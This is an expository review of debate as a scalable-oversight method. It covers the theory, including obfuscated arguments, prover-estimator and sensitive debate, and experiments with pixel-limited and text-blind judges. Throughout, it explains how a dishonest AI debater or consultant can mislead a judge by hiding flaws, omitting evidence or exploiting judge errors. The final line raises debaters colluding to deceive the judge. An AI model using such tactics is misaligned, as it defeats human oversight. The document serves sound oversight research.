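Suppose that each of the 1,000 clauses in a contract has a 0.001 chance of being flawed, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63.2%. An accuser who wants to prove that the contract is flawed is allowed to show the judge ten clauses, and all ten are clean. If the judge ignores how the accuser chose them, the chance of a flaw in the other 990 is still 1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁰, or 62.9%. But a judge who knows that the accuser has read and understood every clause concludes that there is no flaw, because the accuser would have shown it.

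The two judges have identical views and differ only in what they assume about the accuser. Let s be the probability that the accuser finds and shows a flaw if the contract has any. After ten clean clauses, the probability of a flaw is

0.632(1 − s) / (0.632(1 − s) + 0.368)

This is 0 when s = 1, about 15% when s = 0.9, and 46% when s = 0.5. If the accuser searches blindly, with s around 0.01, its silence barely changes the judge's estimate. So the judge can treat silence as evidence only as far as it can trust the accuser's competence and motives, which it usually can't check directly.

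### How many bits the judge has to read

In a long debate, even the transcript may be too long for a judge to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of it the judge could read and still always decide correctly. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting bits of both the original input and the debaters' messages. The debaters may write as much as they want, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

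Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose that a computation is a circuit of s simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, then Alice's value for the gate and for its two inputs. If the three values don't fit together, Alice loses. The total is

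log₂ s + 3

The judge therefore needs to read at most 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates, and at most 43 for one with a trillion. There is also a lower bound. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can consult at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates, so if the answer depends on every one of n input bits, ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this bound by at most about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the questions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra information supplied for each input length.

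They say an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ of a million, the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. The proven maximum rises slowly with the size of the computation.

The bound assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad gate. It also assumes that everybody knows the circuit and that the judge never misreads a gate. A person judging a scientific argument has no such circuit, and "one bit" is a poor measure of the effort needed to understand a disputed sentence. The open problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include debaters with limited computing power and judges whose workings nobody can inspect.

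### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far Bob has always known where Alice went wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, which are built so that he cannot know. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater can tell which.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number designed to be too hard to factor. Alice claims that it is prime. She argues that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X, other than the number itself. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her two claims is false. To say which one, he would need to know something about where the factors lie. If he could keep identifying the false claim as Alice split the range further, he would eventually factor the number. The debate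 has the same structure as the one about counting primes, except that Bob is no longer all-knowing.

In formal logic, Alice can construct such an argument for any false statement F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F"; otherwise it is A. She can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and Bob can only guess which it is.

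Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a careful judge, because Bob's short proof that the test works looks different from Alice's endless list of ranges. They worried about debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could pick sub-claims that an honest one might well have used, each probably true if the answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong. After enough of these, the debater had either a true claim to defend or enough false assumptions to derive the wrong answer easily.

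As far as they could tell, such an argument existed for every physics question they had studied. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so their examples show that the tactic is available but give little evidence of how often it would win.

An honest expert may also have to give a long argument in which an error in any one step would be fatal. A dishonest opponent can then say, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", and an honest opponent would say the same thing about an obfuscated argument. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. This is the case in the contract example where s is close to zero and the accuser's silence is not evidence either way. The judge could tell the honest argument from the dishonest one if the expert could show that an opponent ought to be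 able to find any flaw. But the expert's confidence may come from having seen hundreds of similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify arguments too large for anyone to write down. They came to think that when the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can only be trusted for problems in MA, the class of problems with a proof of polynomial length that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices. In practice, this limits debate to arguments that are small enough to search completely, or robust enough that they fail only if they contain many errors. They doubted that many important decisions can be justified either way. They also expected the problem to affect amplification.

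### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to accept the restriction to arguments that a debater can write down, and to reduce the work people must do to judge them. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step in enough detail for a person to check. Bob reads the whole argument and points to a mistake, and the judge looks only at that step. Alice cannot hide an error in a claim too hard for Bob to assess, because the argument contains no such claims. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

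In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students to learn. Alice searches for studies, excludes those with clear flaws in their methods, and analyses the rest. For each study she excludes, she estimates the probability that a person would agree that it is flawed. If she estimates 3/4 for one study and Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and nobody has to review the other studies. Alice wins if the share of raters who say the study is flawed is close enough to 3/4.

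The number of human judgements needed depends on K, which limits how much small errors in the judgements can affect the final answer. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kε. The judge needs a number of samples proportional to K², which doesn't grow with the length of the argument as long as K stays fixed. Even when K = 1, the judge would have to draw millions of samples to settle one disputed step using the constants in the published protocol, though such constants are usually far from the best possible. A more basic limit is that K can be as large as T for an argument of T steps in which every judgement matters, and then the protocol saves the judge no work.

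The other drawback is Alice's workload. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short in the form an AI system uses can be far too long to produce in a form people can judge. In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Debates that narrow a dispute step by step were attractive because they avoided this work.

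### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the step-by-step narrowing, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach a statement that a person can judge. Alice gets an initial reward that depends on how much Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer. Her only other reward comes from showing that his probabilities were wrong in the direction she named.

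Suppose that exactly one of the q sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 1/q of being false. Alice picks one, and it is almost certainly true, so Bob was off by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about 1/q². She gains almost nothing because she can't point to a real mistake in his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her gains in this way on average, with computing effort comparable to hers.

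Even if Alice is honest and her argument is correct, Bob can now attack it by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its steps. Her argument has to be stable to rule this out. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. Overturning the majority requires flaws in one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If somebody spoils a random quarter of the favourable studies, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ = 4. The claim that none of 1,000 clauses is flawed becomes false if somebody spoils one clause at random. Each clause then has a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong,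 so ρ = 1,000.

An honest Alice can win if she knows whether each of her sub-claims is true and can find a stable way to split the question. Otherwise she may lose even though she is right. Bob's defence against dishonest arguments does not depend on stability, so the risk without it is rejecting right answers rather than accepting wrong ones. In effect, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give up distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest but unstable ones, and let both lose. In software, Alice would need enough tests that her code still looks sound when Bob doubts each of them a little.

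The original preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. A July 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability of each sub-claim, as above. The theorem is still useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts, because the bound on Bob's computing effort contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, about a billion for ten sub-claims. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. In the proof, she commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his, which is awkward to reproduce when both are learning at once.

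### Checking a sub-claim at random

The three researchers who corrected that error also designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states the answer to each. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one.

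Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, not which of them are false. In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the studies that Alice calls favourable must be misdescribed, so checking one of those at random exposes her with probability at least 1/4. In general, Bob can calculate how often to pick each sub-claim so that, if the conclusion is false, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, with the same ρ as before.

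| Alice's conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of hitting a false sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of studies agree, and two thirds do | 4 | at least 1/4 |
| A majority of studies agree, and 50 of 99 do | 50 | at least 1/50 |
| None of 1,000 clauses is flawed | 1,000 | at least 1/1,000 |
| 1,000 bits contain an odd number of ones | 1,000 | at least 1/1,000 |

The chances of catching a false claim multiply across the levels of a debate. After d levels, Bob catches one with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters have to repeat the protocol to make this reliable. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the chance is at least 1 in 1,024 per run, and about 4,700 runs give a 99% chance of catching Alice. Each run ends with one judgement, so the judge has to make thousands of spot checks instead of a few. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion statements a complete search would cover if every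 claim had 99 sub-claims.

Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question instead of on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Such a protocol needs at least on the order of ρᵈ answers, including those Bob predicts for himself, even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's entire tree of sub-claims. To improve on this, a protocol would have to use knowledge of how people reach their judgements, or Bob would need a way to find errors other than by sampling.

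A second debater may be unnecessary if random spot checks are enough to verify the result. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether two AI systems will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful, so they design protocols with a single prover. Earlier work had shown that such protocols cannot work for every computation that relies on outside judgements, because a verifier would have to check every judgement if the result depended on each one. Chen and colleagues assume that the result stays the same when a fraction ε of the judgements is wrong. In the simplest cases, the verifier then has to check a number of judgements roughly proportional to 1/ε.

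They suggest that designers could make a task robust in this sense by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. That protects against a careless rater, but it does not help much with the contract. A prover who wants to hide one flawed clause can lie every time the question about that clause is asked, and those answers are still only a thousandth of the total.

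## Experiments with a judge that sees a few pixels

The theory of revealed facts assumes that the judge draws the right conclusion from whatever the debaters show. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tried the game with a judge that often drew the wrong one. The hidden information was an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of the image.

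The judge was first trained to recognise digits from non-black pixels picked at random. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six, compared with about 10% for guessing. It was then frozen, so it learned nothing more during the debates. In each debate, two players who could see the whole image chose the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, and the player whose digit the judge scored higher won.

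A search program chose the players' moves, without any learning. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score how each would end. The experiment therefore shows what happens when both sides play nearly perfectly with a known judge, but not whether AI systems could learn to play that well.

In one game the image is a 5 and the liar claims that it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which both digits share. The honest player answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie.

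| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment requires a debater to name its answer before revealing any evidence. Without it, the liar wins if the judge rates any of the nine wrong digits most likely, so the liar can begin by hinting at a 3 and end up with an 8. The honest player has to keep the true digit ahead of all nine at once. With precommitment, the honest player only has to beat the digit the liar named, and can look for the pixels that best distinguish it from the true one.

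The rule still let the liar choose any lie. Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. The 88.9% is therefore the share of images for which no lie succeeded, apart from some noise in the search. The comparison with 59.4% on random pixels is fairer than it looks, because in both cases the true digit has to beat all nine others. The honest player's advantage is that it can choose different pixels against each lie.

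Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge often accepted a 5 as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Most of the ink in a 5 is where an 8 would also have ink, so almost any pixel the honest player could reveal fit both digits. The best refutation would have been a black background pixel in the gap where an 8 closes its loop. The honest player could see this gap but had no way to show it to the judge, because the rules allowed players to reveal only non-black pixels.

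### One pixel and a conversation

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two people see the photograph and talk to a judge who doesn't. They can say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image, but each can reveal only one pixel of the photograph in the whole debate.

Suppose Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat and that a small rectangle she has drawn surrounds its green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob then has to make up details about those areas too, and eventually he makes a false claim about a pixel that Alice can reveal.

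Alice rarely needs to reveal her pixel, because if she states the colour of a pixel and Bob doesn't reveal his own to disprove it, he has in effect conceded the claim. One pixel can therefore support a long list of claims, much as checking one number settled the count of primes. In informal games at OpenAI the honest player usually won, and the players generally had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions so that the liar had time to invent details. Irving and colleagues published no win rates for this game.

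### Adding a consultant

The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the opponent contributed anything. A single player choosing pixels might have done just as well. In August 2026, researchers published a larger version that included consultancy.

Each image was shrunk and divided into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, Alice names a class, such as "7" or "shirt", and picks all four cells to support it. In the basic form of debate, Alice names a class, and then she and Bob pick two cells each. Bob tries to lower the judge's confidence in Alice's class and does not have to defend another.

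The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, in which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. This removes simple differences between classes, so the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns.

The experiment measures two kinds of accuracy. Judge accuracy is how often the judge favours the correct class after seeing the cells. Answer accuracy is how often Alice names the correct class. Answer accuracy matters more if debate serves only to train Alice. *my personal research agenda version 1*, which describes an earlier experiment with the same 36-cell digits, points out that Bob may persuade the judge to reject a good answer, which lowers judge accuracy without making Alice's answers worse.

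### A frozen judge and a stronger agent

The first experiments used a judge trained on random cells and then frozen. Alice and Bob searched every possible choice of cells for the best one. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent for consultancy and for debates in which the players take turns choosing one cell. The "whole image" column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees every cell, and "one random view" gives the judge's accuracy with four random cells.

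| Images | Whole image | One random view | Average of all views | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

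Debate beat consultancy on all six collections, by between 5 and 23 percentage points. The consultant did badly because it chose whichever class and cells made the judge most confident, and on whitened FashionMNIST that class was wrong for about half the images. Four cells would have been enough for a consultant that wanted the judge to be right. When the researchers picked the cells that best supported the whole-image classifier's answer, the judge's accuracy came within 2.3 points of that classifier's on every collection.

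The "average of all views" column comes from adjusting the agents' strength. The researchers ranked each agent's possible choices from best to worst and had the agent pick at random from the top k. With k = 1 the agent always makes the best choice, and as k grows it becomes weaker. At the weakest setting the cells are chosen completely at random, and Alice names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Computing this average requires every part of the image, so Alice can do it but a judge limited to one view cannot.

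As the consultant grew stronger, its answers became less accurate on all six collections. The drop ranged from 3 points on MNIST to 23 on whitened MNIST. Debate's accuracy stayed close to its starting level, ending between 4.0 points below the average of all views and 1.8 points above it. Even at whichever strength made debate most accurate, with Alice and Bob equally strong, it beat that average by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four collections.

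So the researchers concluded that the opponent mainly prevents the judge from being fooled. Some rare combinations of cells happen to fool the judge, and a strong consultant finds them. In a debate, the opponent controls half of the cells and can spoil a combination that works only when it is complete. On this reading, the debate adds little information about the image beyond what the judge's average opinion contains.

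The earlier experiment found about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy on MNIST, and *my personal research agenda version 1* presents this as validating the basic setup. The larger study reproduced both numbers, but they are weaker evidence for that setup because Alice would be right 93.5% of the time if nobody selected any evidence.

Judge accuracy, by contrast, rose at first on five of the six collections as the consultant got stronger and chose clearer evidence, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's mistakes. In debate, a stronger Bob generally made Alice's answers slightly more accurate but made the cells harder to read. On whitened MNIST, with both players at full strength, Alice was right 93.3% of the time and the judge 75.8%. Reporting only the judge's verdicts would have made this debate look far less useful for training Alice.

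### Teaching the judge how the evidence was chosen

Like the judge in feature debate, the frozen judge treated its evidence as if nobody had selected it. In the second set of experiments, the judge learned from the cells that Alice and Bob chose. At each step, the agents picked the best cells they could find against the current judge, and the judge then adjusted towards the true label. Each method could try 1,296 combinations per image.

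Irving and colleagues deliberately avoided training the judge during the game, because that requires knowing the right answers and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them. The 2026 researchers accept that their procedure is unrealistic. They used it to imitate a judge that understands how the evidence reaches it, as the theory of debate assumes.

With a trained judge that could also see the class Alice named, the advantage of debate disappeared:

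| Answer accuracy | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two cells at a time | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate, one cell at a time | 88.9% | 65.5% |

Variants in which Bob also had to name a class scored at most 0.8 points above consultancy. The judge had learned to adopt Alice's claim almost every time, but it still gave her claim a lower score when the cells looked wrong for it. This was enough to keep her mostly honest, whereas a judge that always accepted her claim would have left her free to name any class.

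On whitened FashionMNIST, the consultant's answers were correct 50.6% of the time with the frozen judge and 75.5% with the trained one. Both judges saw four cells, so much of the frozen judge's failure came from a lack of skill at reading selected evidence rather than a lack of information. The comparison is inexact because the consultant facing the trained judge searched only about 2% of the possible combinations. But weaker search alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since accuracy with the frozen judge never exceeded 72.5% at any setting of the consultant's strength.

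The researchers found no clear explanation for why debates with more turns did worse. The number of turns made almost no difference against the frozen judge, where the agents could search everything, so the restricted search may partly explain the worse results.

When the trained judge could not see Alice's claim, it did better if its input showed which player had revealed each cell. On MNIST it scored 92.3% with this information and 87.0% when the researchers shuffled the cells between the players. When the judge could see the claim, shuffling made little difference. The judge may have used the players' identities mainly to work out which digit Alice was defending.

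### When both sides name the same answer

Precommitment helped the honest player in the 2018 experiments, where the two players had to defend different digits. The original rules of debate also allow the players to agree, and the 2026 researchers tested this case. Bob named a class right after Alice, and his payoff depended on how far the judge preferred his class to hers. If Alice had named a class that no other class could beat, Bob's best reply was to name the same one. The payoff was then zero whichever cells they revealed, so neither player had a reason to reveal useful ones.

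On MNIST, with a trained judge that could not see the claims, 93.8% of Alice's answers were still correct in this version. The judge scored only 58.4%, slightly worse than the original judge with random cells. To fix this, the researchers let Bob name his class after all the cells were visible. He still had to commit to an alternative, but he could no longer cancel the contest before it started. The judge's accuracy rose to 87.8%, while the accuracy of Alice's answers fell to 88.1%.

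In another design, the researchers trained the judge only to say whether Alice's claim was correct. In most runs, the accuracy of her answers dropped to about 10%, which is chance, even though the judge made fewer errors as training went on. This is probably because a judge can be very accurate by calling every claim false, as long as Alice keeps making false claims. A judge's high accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the system it supervises is useful.

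### Accurate verdicts from empty evidence

A trained judge can reach the right verdict from pixels that are not in themselves evidence for it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. A helper who wants the judge to be right shows it a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The judge learns this code and is always correct, though either patch could have come from either kind of picture.

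An opponent breaks the code by showing the judge sky from a picture of a boat. If the judge may answer "don't know", it learns to give that answer for both patches, and the helper has to show part of the boat. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this with census records. They trained a judge to accept only men, based on one revealed item, and penalised the helper for revealing a person's sex. Without an opponent, the helper signalled the person's sex by revealing education for men and working hours for women. When they required the judge to resist an opponent, the helper went back to revealing sex openly, and a heavier penalty reduced the judge's accuracy to about chance.

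Such a code is less useful to the consultant in the 2026 experiment, whose goal is to make the judge confident, not correct. Given a picture of a boat, it could just as easily show the sky and claim the picture is of an island. Training would therefore teach the judge to distrust both patches even without Bob, which may be one reason he added so little.

### How far the result extends

Averaging all the views worked well because a random piece of a digit or a shirt usually suggests the right class. Random lines from a book seldom help answer a particular question about its plot, so the average opinion of readers who had each seen a few lines could be badly wrong. An opponent might help much more with such questions. Michael reports that text debate kept its advantage over consultancy after his team replaced an easily exploited judge with a better-calibrated one.

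The judges were also very small networks, and the players could not talk except to name a class. As a minimal substitute for language, the researchers let the players attach a one-bit signal to each cell, with no meaning fixed in advance. The players used the signals mostly to repeat Alice's claim, and judge accuracy changed by about one point at most. These experiments don't show whether real arguments can help a judge that has too little evidence.

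At the other extreme, the judge in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) saw no pixels but had plenty of text. Two models that could see the image debated only when they disagreed, and each defended the answer it believed. The judge read their arguments and each model's description of the image. The table gives accuracy on the questions the models disagreed on, averaged over three visual question sets.

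| Model | Alone | As a consultant | In debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate did better for every model, but its lead shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest to 0.6 for the strongest. A judge that consults a weak model hears only that model, but in a debate it also hears a second, often better one. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from hearing a second model rather than from the argument between the two.

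## Experiments with a judge that cannot read the passage

In the image experiments, the players could do little more than point at evidence. When the hidden material is a story, they can also explain what the evidence means and accuse each other of distorting it. Most of the experiments in this section use the hidden-story debates described earlier.

Experimenters mostly use the hard questions from the QuALITY collection. Most readers got these wrong after skimming the text for 45 seconds, but every reader with unlimited time got them right, so experimenters can be fairly sure which answer is correct. They keep that answer and one of the three wrong ones, usually the one that careful readers found most tempting.

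Many of the stories are public-domain science fiction, and Michael and colleagues warn that a model may already have seen them in training. Researchers who use an AI judge therefore have to report how well it does without a debate.

### What a verified quote guarantees

The experimenters tell the judge to trust only the quotes that the software has marked as verified. The mark guarantees only that the words occur in the story, not that the surrounding text supports the debater's reading or that the quote is relevant to the question.

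*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which an alien ship is carrying off a group of people, and the question is what the ship cares about most. Both answers say it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, but the correct one says it is taking them to its masters and the wrong one says bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer used a genuine quote, in which the ship says its masters would be displeased if a passenger arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would want the same. Another writer replied with a second quote, in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. A judge who had seen only the first quote could not have known that the second existed.

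The writer on the correct side also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A claim like this concerns the whole text, so no quote can verify it, though a single quote could refute it. The claim therefore becomes more credible if an opponent who has read the story and wants to win fails to produce such a quote.

The software can also be too strict. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, required an exact match, so a quote marked as unverified was not necessarily invented. The debater might have made an innocent copying mistake. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes after being told not to.

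Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotes matter, using GPT-4-Turbo as debater, consultant and judge. When they removed the quotes and left the arguments, the judge became less accurate, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments and left the quotes, the judge became more accurate than when it had both. The arguments apparently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because text with arguments is more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

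Kenton and colleagues infer that the checking tool may contribute more to the judge's accuracy than the arguments do. They add that such a tool may be unrealistic for people supervising a superhuman system. Software can match a string in a fixed text, but string matching can't confirm that a market will grow or that a proof idea is promising.

### Judges with a little time to read

In the earliest experiments on these questions, judges could open the story but didn't have enough time to read it. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

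The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds for each question. They could scroll through the whole story and click on a snippet to see it in context. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and snippets | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

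The ranges cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. In every group, the snippets raised accuracy and adding the arguments lowered it slightly. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey mistrusted the arguments, and many of those workers had stopped using them.

One possible reason was that neither writer had responded to the other, so the two-turn experiment added a counter-argument for each side. Its 16 judges had done well in a pilot and had up to five minutes for each judgement. With only the story and snippets, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong about 17% of the time, and otherwise abstained. They were right 72.8% of the time when they also saw the first arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the counter-arguments too. The researchers then increased the penalty for wrong answers, which made judges abstain more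 often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

### An opponent instead of a consultant

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and they made the debates longer. Most of their debaters belonged to a university debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. For each turn, it produced 16 arguments, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Their debates had three rounds and at most 900 words.

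The first two rows of the table come from Michael and colleagues and the last two from Khan and colleagues.

| Debaters or consultant | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The result for human debaters comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The ten-point difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not fully controlled, because the team collected debates from February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June. Khan and colleagues found the same ten-point difference, which makes the result more believable. They collected 953 judgements from 21 people on 47 questions. Their 60% figure for people who saw no debate comes from a separate batch of 24 questions,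 so the 28-point gain over that group is less exact than the gain over consultancy.

The AI judge in the last row scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. Michael and colleagues estimated that people could also score at most 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

Debates between people were also shorter than human consultancies. They took 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies took 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. The scoring rule described earlier penalises extra rounds and misplaced confidence, and a judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people and −1.24 after human consultancies, so those in consultancies would have scored higher on average by stopping at once at 50%.

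Adding an opponent had no detectable benefit when GPT-4 did the arguing. In each round, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because they could spot its clumsy lies but could never be fully convinced that it was honest.

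Kenton and colleagues tested whether the advantage of debate extends beyond QuALITY. They added yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles and very hard science questions for which the debaters, but not the judge, could read an expert's explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged. Debate gave better verdicts than consultancy or no help for three of the four. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than without one. Every judge did best when it could simply read the text, including Gemma 7B, so nobody would choose a debate over the source if the judge had room for the source. (The tasks in the same study that hid nothing gave a less favourable picture of debate.)

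In another comparison, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant, or one of the debaters, defend the answer the model had chosen. That answer was right for 88% of the hidden-text questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 88%. Judges were more accurate overall with this kind of consultant than with this kind of debate, but they noticed the model's mistakes much more often when an opponent attacked them.

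### How a consultant misleads by leaving things out

A dishonest consultant can mislead the judge without inventing anything, by quoting the passages that seem to support its answer and leaving out those that refute it. Khan and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts in their consultancies and found that in 74% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge's willingness to believe a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence contributed to only 14%. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, missing evidence contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts, and dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

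The judge can ask for contrary evidence, and careful questioning sometimes brought it out. But if the consultant produces none, the judge can't easily tell whether there is none to find or the consultant is hiding it. Suppose half of all consultants are dishonest. An honest one produces nothing damaging 90% of the time, because there is little to find, and a dishonest one produces nothing 80% of the time, because it conceals what there is. After such a reply, the probability that the consultant is honest rises only from 50% to

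0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

Now suppose that an opponent does the searching. It finds a damaging passage 80% of the time if the answer is false, and something that looks damaging 10% of the time if the answer is true. If the opponent comes back with nothing, the probability that the answer is true rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

This fits Michael and colleagues' observation that judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though the consultants quoted more of the story per round. The researchers suggest that a consultant has to support every claim with evidence because nobody has reason to believe it otherwise, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it.

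However, the opponent will reveal the missing passage only if it is trying to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that advanced debaters might instead collaborate to deceive the judge.

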